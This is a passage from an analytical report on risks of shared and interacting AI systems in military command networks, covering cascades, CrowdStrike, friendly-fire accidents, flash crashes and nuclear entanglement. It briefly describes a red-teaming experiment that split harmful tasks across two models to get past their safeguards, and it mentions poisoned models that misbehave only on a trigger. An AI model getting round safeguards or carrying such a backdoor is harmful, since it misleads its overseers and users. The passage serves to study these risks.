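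In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues studied a related effect, the extent to which shared components cause the same people to be rejected everywhere. They found that training systems on the same data reliably made outcomes more uniform. Sharing a general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it to each task. This is mildly encouraging for armed forces because it suggests that two units can start from one model and still end up with tools that behave differently.

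Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' preferences had been unrelated, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20 per cent received none. Some applicants are unsuitable, so some of the agreement between firms is legitimate. But the simulation shows that having many separate decisions may give little protection. If one headquarters' model overlooks an object, the models at twenty others may overlook it too.

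### Networks that need each other

The cascade formula treats every system alike, but real systems often depend on one another in pairs. Power stations need computers to control them, and those computers need electricity. In 2010 Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published a model of this mutual dependence in *Nature*. It was prompted partly by a 2003 blackout in Italy, in which failures passed back and forth between the power grid and its communications network.

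The model has two networks, and each node in one needs a particular partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. When some nodes in one network fail, their partners fail too, which breaks the second network into pieces. The nodes cut off from its main body then stop working, and this disables more nodes in the first network. The process continues until no more nodes fail.

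If each node has an average of four randomly placed connections, a single network keeps a connected core until about 75 per cent of its nodes are lost, and the core shrinks gradually. When two such networks depend on each other, losing about 39 per cent of the nodes in one destroys both. At that point the share of nodes still working drops suddenly from about 31 per cent to almost none, so operators who judged the danger by how much was still running would get little warning.

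Real networks are not random, and many parts can manage for a while without their partners. For example, a headquarters has generators, and a radar can keep working without the common operating picture. The same research group found that the collapse becomes gradual when enough nodes can work alone. The finding of sudden collapse therefore applies best to forces that have removed their backups. Maier warned of the same loss when a system of systems becomes monolithic. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) identifies electricity and information technology as hubs from which failures in civilian infrastructure often escalate. Military bases commonly draw on both.

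### What American forces now share

All the US combatant commands use Maven, so a flaw in it could reach them all. The choice of language models is only slightly wider. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported in August that the Pentagon's general AI portal had gone from one family of models to three. The models also depend on data centres. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for its main shared cloud contract, so Google now supplies both a model and some of the computing.

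Separate AI systems can share training data without anyone planning it. Rival companies train their language models on much of the same public text. Military image models need labelled pictures of military equipment, which are scarce, so developers have good reason to reuse the same collections. If a collection has few pictures of launchers under camouflage nets, every model trained on it may be poor at finding launchers hidden this way.

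An officer who consults three models may therefore get much less than three independent opinions. The models could run on the same platform in the same data centre and read the same intelligence reports, so the officer might also count one report several times. As in the ten-system example, the risk depends on what fraction of their failures the models share, and nobody has published that fraction for any military AI system.

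### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers that ran its protective software on Windows. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and some emergency call centres lost service. Many of the computers could not stay on long enough to download a fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

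There was no attacker. The computers failed together because they shared one piece of software, and no computer had to infect another. In some organisations, the failures then cascaded. Delta Air Lines restarted its machines but struggled to match crews to aircraft, and it cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main rivals recovered sooner. The update did not affect computers with other operating systems, so diversity limited the damage.

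The 8.5 million machines were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but the disruption was so large because CrowdStrike's customers included many big organisations that other people relied on. Market share is therefore a poor guide to the harm a common cause can do. A command platform with 100,000 users is far smaller, but its users include the people who direct air strikes and missile defences. Maven has one protection that many of CrowdStrike's customers lacked, because it runs in separate versions for different levels of secrecy. If the department updates those versions at different times, it could notice a fault in one before it reached the others.

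### When a supplier's model is withdrawn

A contract dispute can also force the military to remove software from many systems at once. Maven used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, to analyse intelligence. Early in 2026 Anthropic insisted on contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous weapons. The department refused, saying it must be free to use its software for all lawful purposes, and then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. President Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude, which by then was widely embedded in military platforms, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

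The Pentagon took months to stop using Anthropic's products. US forces were using them in the war with Iran, and Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March that it would take more than a month just to begin the change (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). By September, Maven had switched to other models and about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Michael also said that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. In early October the BBC learned that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

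The courts have disagreed about the designation, which rests on two different laws. In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion in a separate case, by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, which was still open in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

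The military managed the withdrawal by continuing to use Claude while it prepared replacements, and there is no public evidence that an operation suffered. Michael, who is not neutral in the dispute, said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. The episode is good evidence that one decision about one supplier can force changes across many classified systems at once, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a model suddenly became unavailable during a battle.

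Having several suppliers makes losing one easier to bear, but suppliers can share objections as well as software faults. OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. After internal and public criticism, it added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted, Scientific American reported. If the department demanded a use that several companies opposed, it could lose more than one model.

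### Why one compromised source reaches further

An attacker who wants to corrupt ten separate systems has to find a way into each. If all ten get their software or data from one source, the attacker can try to corrupt that source and rely on normal distribution to reach them all. The recipients will usually accept what they receive because they have good reason to trust the source. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network management software. About 18,000 customers received the update, but the intruders went on to exploit only a small fraction of them, including nine US federal agencies.

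AI adds more places to attack. In *SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run an AI system, from training data and model weights to cloud providers and update channels. They warn that a compromise in this chain can create a shared risk for otherwise unconnected organisations. In their main example, an electricity company uses an AI assistant that consults suppliers' manuals and notices. An adversary alters one of these sources, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and an operator under pressure accepts it. The common-cause failure then becomes a cascade as other tools reuse the same false information, which delays the repair.

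Poisoned training data can be harder to find than a bad update. People notice a crashed computer at once, but a poisoned model may work normally until it receives the input the attacker chose. If ten commands share the model, they may also share the tests that missed the problem. A command with a different model could notice that its results differed from the others'.

### The case for one well-kept system

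Defenders of integration reply that separate systems are often neglected. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who is responsible for defending the Pentagon's networks, said in September that the military had put off maintaining its systems for three decades, to its "potential peril". According to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026), he also said that AI had made the problem more urgent, because attackers can now chain together weaknesses that each seem minor. Stanton wants standard systems that operators know as well as a crew knows its tank. With one system, a team can install a fix once, watch one set of logs and concentrate its best people on defending it.

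Invented numbers help show how strong this argument is. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking into each of ten old systems, but only a 2 per cent chance of breaking into a single modern system that could do the work of all ten.

| | Ten old systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of functions compromised | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one is compromised | 65% | 2% |
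| Chance that all ten are compromised | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 50 |

The shared system is much better on the first two measures and much worse on the last. Which measure matters depends on the harm. If the ten separate systems hold copies of the same secret, a break-in at any one of them exposes it, so the shared system is safer. The separate systems are safer when the force needs at least one working system to keep fighting.

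The figure of 1 in 10 billion is also too low, because the old systems are unlikely to be independent. Many may run the same outdated operating system. If a tenth of the successful attacks would work on all ten systems, the chance of losing them all is about 1 in 100, which is still half the chance of losing the shared system. An armed force that keeps old systems apart without checking what they have in common may be less protected than it thinks.

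Stanton does not think standardisation removes the danger of cascades. He said he would not allow an AI agent to change the network's settings unless its operators understood what it was doing, because the change might cut off soldiers during a fight.

### When diversity is worth its cost

Diversity helps most when the systems have different reasons to fail. The results from Knight and Leveson and from Kim and colleagues suggest that using systems from different authors or companies is often not enough, because the same cases tend to be hard for all of them. Using systems that rely on different kinds of evidence is likely to help more. For example, fog that hides a vehicle from two cameras, whoever wrote their software, may hardly affect a radar.

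Someone also has to know what to do when the systems disagree. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway signals controlled by two separately written programs. If the results differ, the lights turn red and the trains stop. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between two programs disconnects the automatic control of certain wing surfaces, and the crew can still land safely by other means. Air defence often has no such safe default. If one model classifies an approaching object as a missile and another classifies it as an airliner, both firing and waiting could kill people. Disagreement is still valuable if it comes early enough for someone to look again, but with only seconds left it may only add confusion.

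Producing N independent versions of a program costs about N times as much as producing one, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The buyer must also test, secure and update every version. Crews have to learn more than one tool, and the tools have to exchange data, which brings back some of the problems that integration was meant to solve. Knight and Leveson expected that few projects could afford to duplicate everything and that engineers would duplicate only the most critical functions. A command network, for example, might have two ways to identify aircraft but only one way to order spare parts.

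Language models have made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program, and people have begun to experiment with producing many from one specification. Far more military projects could then afford to use diverse versions. But if one model writes all the versions, or several models with similar weaknesses do, the versions may fail together more often than those the 27 students wrote. Before relying on such versions, a buyer would need to repeat the 1986 experiment with them and count how often they fail on the same cases.

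## Behaviour that appears only when systems are combined

Using better or more varied components does little to prevent failures that arise from how the components interact. Suppose two drones watch a northern and a southern sector. Every ten minutes, each drone's software checks a shared map and sends the drone to any sector that has none. A single drone moves back and forth and covers each sector half the time. Two drones that start in different sectors stay where they are, so both sectors are always covered. But if both start in the north, the map shows the south as empty, so both fly there. The north is then empty, so both fly back. This can continue indefinitely, with the two drones covering no more than one would.

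This is emergent behaviour, which *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines as behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its components and that nobody can deduce from the single components. There are two ways to check for it, and the drones' behaviour passes both. The behaviour should disappear when the parts run separately, and each part should still meet its own specification while the behaviour is happening.

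A component bug fails the second check. A drone with a faulty compass flies to the wrong place whether or not another drone is nearby, so a test of that drone alone can reveal the fault. A correlated failure, such as the CrowdStrike outage, is a bug in many machines at once and needs no interaction between them. Emergence is also different from surprise, which depends on what the observer knew. An engineer who predicted that the drones would shuttle would not be surprised, but the shuttling would still be emergent.

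Philosophers use the word "emergent" in a weaker and a stronger sense. In 1997 Mark Bedau called behaviour weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules but can be found only by working through the rules step by step, as a simulation does. Strongly emergent behaviour cannot be deduced even from complete knowledge of the parts. David Chalmers, who defends the idea, thinks consciousness is the only clear example.

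Claims in the military literature depend only on the idea that tests of single parts can miss behaviour that a simulation or trial of the whole could reveal. If a command network's behaviour were irreducible to that of its parts, testing it would be largely pointless, and no known accident requires that explanation. Simulating the whole can still be infeasible. The drones are easy to simulate because they have one rule and four possible starting arrangements, two of which cause the shuttling. To simulate a network of AI agents, engineers would need the same models, stored memories and messages as the real network. They would also have to run the simulation many times, because the same input can produce different outputs, and guess how an enemy's systems would respond.

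### Perrow and the carrier crews

Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether good organisation can prevent accidents that arise from interactions. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* classified hazardous systems by how tightly their parts are coupled and by whether their interactions are linear or complex. On an assembly line, interactions are linear, because a stopped machine holds up the next one and everyone can see why. In a nuclear plant they are complex, because one leak can affect a pump, a gauge and a safety valve that seem unrelated. The plant is also tightly coupled, so operators have little time to work out what is happening.

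The people who run such a system face conflicting demands. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) summarises the argument that tight coupling requires central authority, because a small mishap can quickly become a disaster, while complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand how the system works. Perrow concluded that an organisation cannot fully meet both demands, so some accidents are unavoidable. He called them "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent.

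The false missile alarm of 1979 is an example. Ding reports that a circuit at a ground station failed for a moment just as test data entered the warning computers. The last block of live messages was numbered 001 and the test data happened to begin at 002, so the numbering showed no break. Few designers would have planned for that coincidence. The alarm ended because officers could still check with the sensor stations directly.

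Perrow's critics studied organisations that seemed to be exceptions to his conclusion, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *Organizing for Reliability*, a book on this research, notes that these groups could not learn by trial and error, since a single error could be catastrophic, yet the best of them were nearly free of errors. They achieved this partly by using different authority structures for normal work, busy periods and emergencies. On a carrier's flight deck, for example, officers direct routine operations, but even a junior sailor who notices a danger can halt them. The crew can therefore switch between central and local control.

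This is a good reply to Perrow, but it may not extend to a joint network. A flight deck belongs to one ship, whose crew practises the same operations repeatedly, while a network has many owners who change their equipment at different times. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also think the findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The jets that the Gettysburg fired on in 2024 were returning to a carrier, the kind of ship that the high-reliability researchers admired. Whatever reliability the carrier's crew had achieved did not protect its pilots from an escort, and investigators blamed poor cohesion across the strike group.

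### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Both flights were part of Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Iraq's Kurds by keeping Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. The weather was clear, and an AWACS radar plane was controlling the fighters and the helicopters. According to *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident* (Leveson, Allen and Storey), all the equipment worked as intended, except perhaps the system for identifying friendly aircraft.

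The Army and the Air Force had come to follow different rules. Fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before any other allied aircraft entered. The helicopters had an official exception because they flew so often to a town just inside the zone, but nobody told the F-15 pilots. The helicopter pilots did not know that they had to change their radio frequency and identification code inside the zone. Changing frequency would not have let them talk to the fighters anyway, because the F-15s had new anti-jamming radios that the Black Hawks lacked.

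Aboard the AWACS, one controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and another handled those inside it. Crews did not usually hand helicopters over to the second controller, because helicopters seldom went far into the zone. This time they flew deep into it, where mountains hid them from radar, and the crew dropped the helicopter symbol from the display. At his court martial, the senior director said that commanders on the ground were receiving the same display live, and that the crew did not want to send them an inaccurate position. If his account is right, the crew removed a reminder that friendly helicopters were there because they wanted to keep the shared display accurate.

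Two minutes after entering the zone, the lead F-15 pilot detected a slow, low-flying aircraft. It gave no lasting reply to his identification signals. The controllers first told him that they had no radar contact there, then that they had one, but they did not tell him it might be friendly. He flew past and mistook the Black Hawks, which carried extra fuel tanks on their sides, for Iraqi Hinds. He asked his wingman to confirm, and the wingman answered "tally two". The wingman later testified that he meant only that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took the answer as confirmation, and both pilots fired.

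In *Friendly Fire*, Snook calls the accident "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization" and explains it by "practical drift", the slow separation of what people do from what the written procedures require. Each unit's habits suited its own daily work, and the units rarely depended closely on one another, so little happened to correct the differences. When they had to coordinate within minutes, each relied on the others to behave in ways they no longer did.

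The case does not fit either theory neatly. Perrow attributes the danger to tight coupling, but these units had been coupled too loosely for years and became tightly coupled only in the last few minutes. The reliability researchers value experienced people's freedom to work around procedures, but that kind of freedom let the units' practices diverge. A chart that labels a network's links "tight" or "loose" would not show this danger, because the coupling changed with the situation.

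Leveson and colleagues dispute Snook's claim that the handover was missed because a broken computer terminal interfered with communication between the two controllers. They point out that crews did not hand over helicopters even when the controllers sat side by side. They put more weight on "asynchronous evolution", in which one part of an organisation changes and the others do not. After the operation's mission changed in 1991, for example, commanders reorganised its staff without updating the plan, and abolished the post that linked the Army helicopters' headquarters with the Air Force's.

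The pilots' choices make the accident look less inevitable. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) found that the pilots were required to report any unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS who could stop an attack, but did not. Officials told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat and that the pilots had no need to hurry. A radio call to that officer might have saved the 26 people who died. The shootdown was therefore partly emergent and partly a breach of the rules, as many accidents probably are.

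Closer integration would have helped in 1994. Afterwards, the Air Force added the helicopters' flight times to the daily order that pilots receive. But a digital network can drift too, if one headquarters postpones an update or invents a workaround that others do not know about. *Distributed Judgment* (2026), from the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank, applies Perrow's ideas to Air Force command. It recommends coupling information tightly and decisions loosely, except where the risk demands tight control. The Black Hawk case supports the advice about information, since the F-15 pilots lacked facts that others had. But it is also a warning about coupling decisions loosely, because the requirement to report was a safeguard and the pilots acted as if they needed no permission.

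### Why testing the parts does not certify the whole

Testers can examine each system thoroughly and still miss behaviour that arises only when the systems interact. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 1,048,555 combinations of two or more. If each combination took an hour to test and a team worked around the clock, it would need about eight days for the pairs, 48 days for the groups of three and almost 120 years for every combination. A twenty-first system would add only 20 pairs but would roughly double the total number of combinations.

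Testers don't have to test each combination separately. A trial with all twenty systems running tests every pair at once, and testers can then vary the conditions. If each system has two settings, there are again over a million arrangements, but eight well-chosen runs are enough to try every pair of settings for every two systems. These runs would catch the shuttling drones, because both drones would start in the north in at least one run. The method works well when most faults depend on only a few settings. Richard and colleagues caution that nobody has confirmed this for networks of AI agents.

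Their review gives a broader reason for doubt. They examined 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 practices for testing military AI and autonomous systems. These practices rest on eight assumptions:

- Testers can mark out the range of things the system might do.
- They can specify its inputs in advance.
- Its set of connections to other systems and tools is fixed.
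- Repeated trials are comparable.
- Test results stay valid until someone declares a change.
- The system's objective does not change.
- A part behaves in the whole much as it did alone.
- A person can supervise the system effectively.

AI agents weaken all eight. An agent may choose which databases to consult, remember earlier work and change its priorities as events unfold. Agents also communicate differently from ordinary programs, which exchange data through an interface that engineers specify in advance, so that a tester can check both sides against the specification. An agent may send another agent a paragraph it has just written, and the paragraph's effect depends on how the second agent interprets it.

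Richard and colleagues identify four ways an assembly of agents can go wrong. The assembly can behave in a way that testers cannot trace to any one component. Agents can produce results that are each valid but contradict one another. An error can gain credibility as agents relay it, as in the example of the supposed attack boat. How engineers connect the agents can also affect the outcome as much as which agents they choose. The review calls only the first of these "emergence", but contradictory results also meet the definition used here, because they can occur without any agent breaking its specification.

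One of the review's scenarios involves such a contradiction. A commander gives a planning system a campaign objective, and the system drafts possible courses of action over a long planning period. It updates them without waiting for instructions when the enemy moves, the weather changes or new intelligence arrives. It also keeps its earlier work, so old options influence new ones. A coordinating agent divides the planning of supplies, strikes and intelligence collection among three other agents and then combines their answers.

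Each agent's plan may be sound on its own but depend on a different timetable or different positions for the forces. Suppose the supply plan keeps a brigade at a port until its fuel arrives on day five, the strike plan needs the brigade inland on day three, and the collection plan sends drones to watch the target from day four. Testing each agent separately would find nothing wrong, but the combined plan would move the brigade two days before its fuel arrived and attack a target that no drone had yet observed.

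Staff officers might once have noticed the problem while talking to one another, but the coordinating agent has replaced those conversations. A rule that all three agents must use one table of dates and positions would prevent this clash, but not one caused by an assumption that nobody had thought to put in the table. The same inputs can also produce different plans on different days, so a tester who repeats the exercise may not see the clash again.

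The scenario is hypothetical, and the review relied mainly on public descriptions of test methods, so classified programmes may already have better ones. The review is good evidence that the published methods leave a gap, but it included no tests of military systems, so it cannot show how often that gap leads to failure.

### What experiments with several agents have found

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli demonstrated emergence among language models in an experiment published in *Science Advances* in 2025. They repeatedly paired models from a larger group and rewarded each pair when both models chose the same name from a list. Each model had a record of only its own recent rounds, but whole groups settled on a single name without central direction. Groups could also strongly favour a name for which the individual models had shown no preference, so testing one model alone would not have revealed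 the group's bias.

Combining models can also defeat safeguards that work on each model alone. Richard and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by using two models together, but less than 3 per cent with either alone. The attacker could give a capable model the difficult but harmless parts of a task and a weaker, less guarded model the harmful parts. Because this was deliberate misuse, it is little evidence of how often a network would go wrong without an attacker.

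Emde and colleagues (2026), also cited in the review, found that the software framework linking the agents affected performance about as much as the choice of model. A buyer who tests only the model therefore misses the effect of the framework, which is comparably important.

However, many reported effects of teamwork between agents may be due to chance. According to the review, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) found that the effects reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs. If one design succeeds in about 70 per cent of trials, and each design is tried 100 times, a rival's success rate would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The same standard applies to claims of harm and claims of benefit.

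None of these experiments took place in a working command network, so they apply to military systems only by analogy. The analogy seems fairly strong for contradictory plans, because any group that divides its work can make inconsistent assumptions. It is weaker for the naming game, in which many copies of a model repeated one simple task. Darius and colleagues explore further possibilities, such as trading agents that destabilise an electricity market by all trading in the same direction. Their scenarios are constructed, so they can help identify a risk but not measure it.

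### Poor engineering or a useful warning

Calling a failure "emergent" can make it seem inevitable even when it was preventable. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, which it could not store exactly. Each count was wrong by about a ten-millionth of a second, but after 100 hours the error had grown to a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the battery looked for the missile in the wrong place.

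Specialists already knew about the fault and had written a correction. Ding reports that they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. He argues that this was not a "normal accident", since people understood the cause and had a remedy. It was not emergent either, because a long enough test of one battery would have revealed it. Ding blames a development process that kept contractors too far from the soldiers who used their software. By contrast, he finds that developers reduced the risks during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul by repeatedly revising their software with its users.

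His objection is a good reason to look for ordinary faults first, but it does not rule out emergent behaviour. The radios in the Black Hawks and the F-15s worked, and so did the software in the drone example. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises both Perrow's theory and the reliability research for confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires, but reliable parts can still be dangerous together. Nancy Leveson told the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed". On this view, good engineering includes designing how the parts interact. The word "emergent" is useful only if investigators can say which parts interacted and how.

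Some designers want emergence. In 1987 the programmer Craig Reynolds made simulated birds flock without a leader by giving each one three rules: avoid collisions, match your neighbours' direction and speed, and stay close to them. In a 2016 US test, fighter jets released 103 small drones that flew in formation and made decisions as a group. A swarm like this can carry on after losing some drones because it has no single leader. Richard and colleagues also treat emergence as a possible benefit, and say testers should show that wanted emergent behaviour is reliable and unwanted behaviour is unlikely.

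That is easier for a swarm of identical drones from one designer than for a command network. Kramer (2016) uses Perrow's theory and a study of a military task force to criticise enthusiasm for self-organising, networked forces. He argues that enthusiasts overlook hidden connections between units, and that self-organisation works only in extremely small networks whose units process information perfectly.

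Even the two drones can have a hidden connection, through the delay before the map shows that one has left. Their designer could stop the shuttling by making each drone wait for a random time of up to a minute, check the map again and leave only if the other sector is still empty. Usually one would leave first and the other would stay. With a delay of five seconds, both would leave about 16 per cent of the time, and they would almost certainly separate within a few rounds. If jamming lengthened the delay to 30 seconds, both would leave 75 per cent of the time. With a delay of a minute or more, they would always leave together, and the shuttling would return even though both drones were following their rules.

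## When opposing networks react to each other

One designer could change the rules of both drones, but nobody controls both systems when they belong to rivals. The systems can then escalate together even while each follows rules its owner thinks sensible.

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a harmless example on Amazon, where two sellers were each asking more than $1.7 million for a textbook about flies. The first seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of updates therefore raised the price by about 27 per cent, and ten rounds multiplied it by nearly 11. It passed $23 million before anyone stepped in.

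Such a loop grows if the two sides' response factors multiply to more than one. Suppose one navy answers every ten extra patrols by its rival with 13 of its own, and the rival answers every ten with nine. Since 1.3 times 0.9 is 1.17, each round of replies is 17 per cent larger than the last. If the rival answered with only seven, the product would be 0.91 and the contest would die out. Each navy knows only its own factor, so neither can tell which will happen.

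### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff at two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

Prices were already falling that day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company set its software to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

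At first, many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second. These firms avoid holding much for long, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts. They also traded heavily with one another, which raised the volume. The fund's software responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and the price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

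At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. By then the disruption had spread to individual shares, some of which sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m.

The fund's software treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. That is usually reasonable, but here much of the volume came from fast traders trading the same contracts among themselves. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's records, found that these traders behaved as they had on the previous three days and did not cause the crash, though their selling seems to have deepened it.

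The official account is also incomplete. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to "spoofing", or placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before anyone can accept. US prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the crash. An enemy could similarly use false signals to provoke an automated force.

### The argument for a "flash war"

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, warned in *Army of None* (2018) that interacting military systems could produce a "flash war". He argued that a force that reacts faster has an advantage, so each side gives more decisions to machines even if both would prefer a slower contest. This is already true of missile and cyber defence, where people are often too slow, but less obviously true of decisions about whether to widen a war, for which governments often have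 hours or days.

The next step in the argument, and its strongest, is that neither side can test its systems against the other's, because enemies keep their software secret. In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Eckersley (2018) called interactions between systems, especially those of opposing nations, the greatest risk of military AI. Traders whose software behaves badly can study years of market data, but armed forces have almost no record of automated networks fighting each other.

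A flash war also requires the reactions to escalate. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* argues that they might, because a system built to win battles may select escalation as the best immediate move even when both sides would do better with restraint. But designers can limit how a system responds. For example, a ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles does not attack the country that launched them. The risk is greater if the same network also recommends strikes on the launchers.

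Finally, escalation happens only if people fail to stop it in time. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes a scenario in which an AI system reports that Chinese paratroopers are on their way to Taiwan. With only minutes to respond, commanders might accept the system's advice, so requiring their approval would delay escalation but not prevent it.

Opposing military networks resemble markets in their feedback and secrecy, since traders also hide their methods. But in the flash crash, the exchange could stop all traders at once, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. A flash war would be harder to stop because enemies have no common authority to impose a pause, and no one can undo the sinking of a ship.

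However, physical forces move much more slowly than orders. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes 20 minutes to travel 300 kilometres, and a warship at 30 knots needs more than five hours. Ammunition also runs out. So a war between distant fleets would probably leave people some time to intervene, while jamming, cyberattacks and exchanges at close range might not. No flash war has happened, but that is only partly reassuring because few opposing forces have yet automated enough for one.

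### What joining adds

A clash between two isolated ships is a single incident, but in a joined force it can change what distant units do. Suppose a drone hits a frigate. The network raises alert levels, points satellites at the enemy's missile bases and moves refuelling aircraft to cover the gap the frigate leaves. Each step is defensive, but the enemy sees several commands act at once, as they would before a large attack. If the enemy's network responds across its own force, the first network will detect that and may react in turn.

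Joining commands into one network also changes what a rival sees during a false alarm. If ten separate commands each have one false alarm a year, the rival sees a single command go on alert ten times. If every alarm alerts the whole force, the rival sees the whole force go on alert ten times. The commands can also use the network to check one another's alarms, as direct contact with sensor stations ended the alarm of 1979. If checking stops nine alarms in ten, the rival sees only one alert a year, but that alert still involves the whole force.

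The enemy also gains a reason to attack shared parts. A relay that serves a whole region is worth hitting early, even in a limited fight, unlike one that serves a single battery. If the regional relay is hit, the defender loses contact with many units at once and cannot easily tell whether the attacker wanted to win a local battle or to blind the region before a bigger one.

### When conventional and nuclear forces share links

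This ambiguity is most dangerous when the shared part also serves nuclear forces. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, calls such overlap "entanglement". His *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect the heat of missile launches. They warn of nuclear attack but also help defences shoot down conventional missiles, so China or Russia would have a good reason to disable them in a conventional war.

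Acton describes three ways the attack on the satellites could lead to nuclear war. American leaders might misread it as preparation for a nuclear strike. They might fear losing control of their own nuclear forces and feel pressure to use them first. Or they might think they were about to lose their ability to find and destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons, and attack while they still could. Cyber operations add another problem, because an intruder who is only spying on a warning system can look like one preparing to disable it.

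Invented numbers can illustrate the argument's force and a limit to it. Suppose American leaders think there is a 1 per cent chance that an enemy is preparing a nuclear attack, and that an enemy preparing one would disable the satellites 90 per cent of the time. If the satellites served only nuclear warning, an enemy fighting a conventional war might attack them just 1 per cent of the time. An attack on the satellites would then raise the leaders' estimate from 1 per cent to about 48 per cent. If the satellites also helped conventional defences, an enemy fighting a conventional war might attack them 30 per cent of the time, and the estimate would rise only to about 3 per cent.

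Entanglement makes each attack weaker evidence of nuclear intent, but it also makes such attacks about 16 times more common. Leaders would have to judge the evidence after losing some of the sensors that could reassure them, and even a 3 per cent chance of nuclear attack might frighten them into acting.

There are few real cases to learn from. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck Russian early-warning radars, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is evidence that such strikes do not automatically lead to nuclear use. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear attack to follow.

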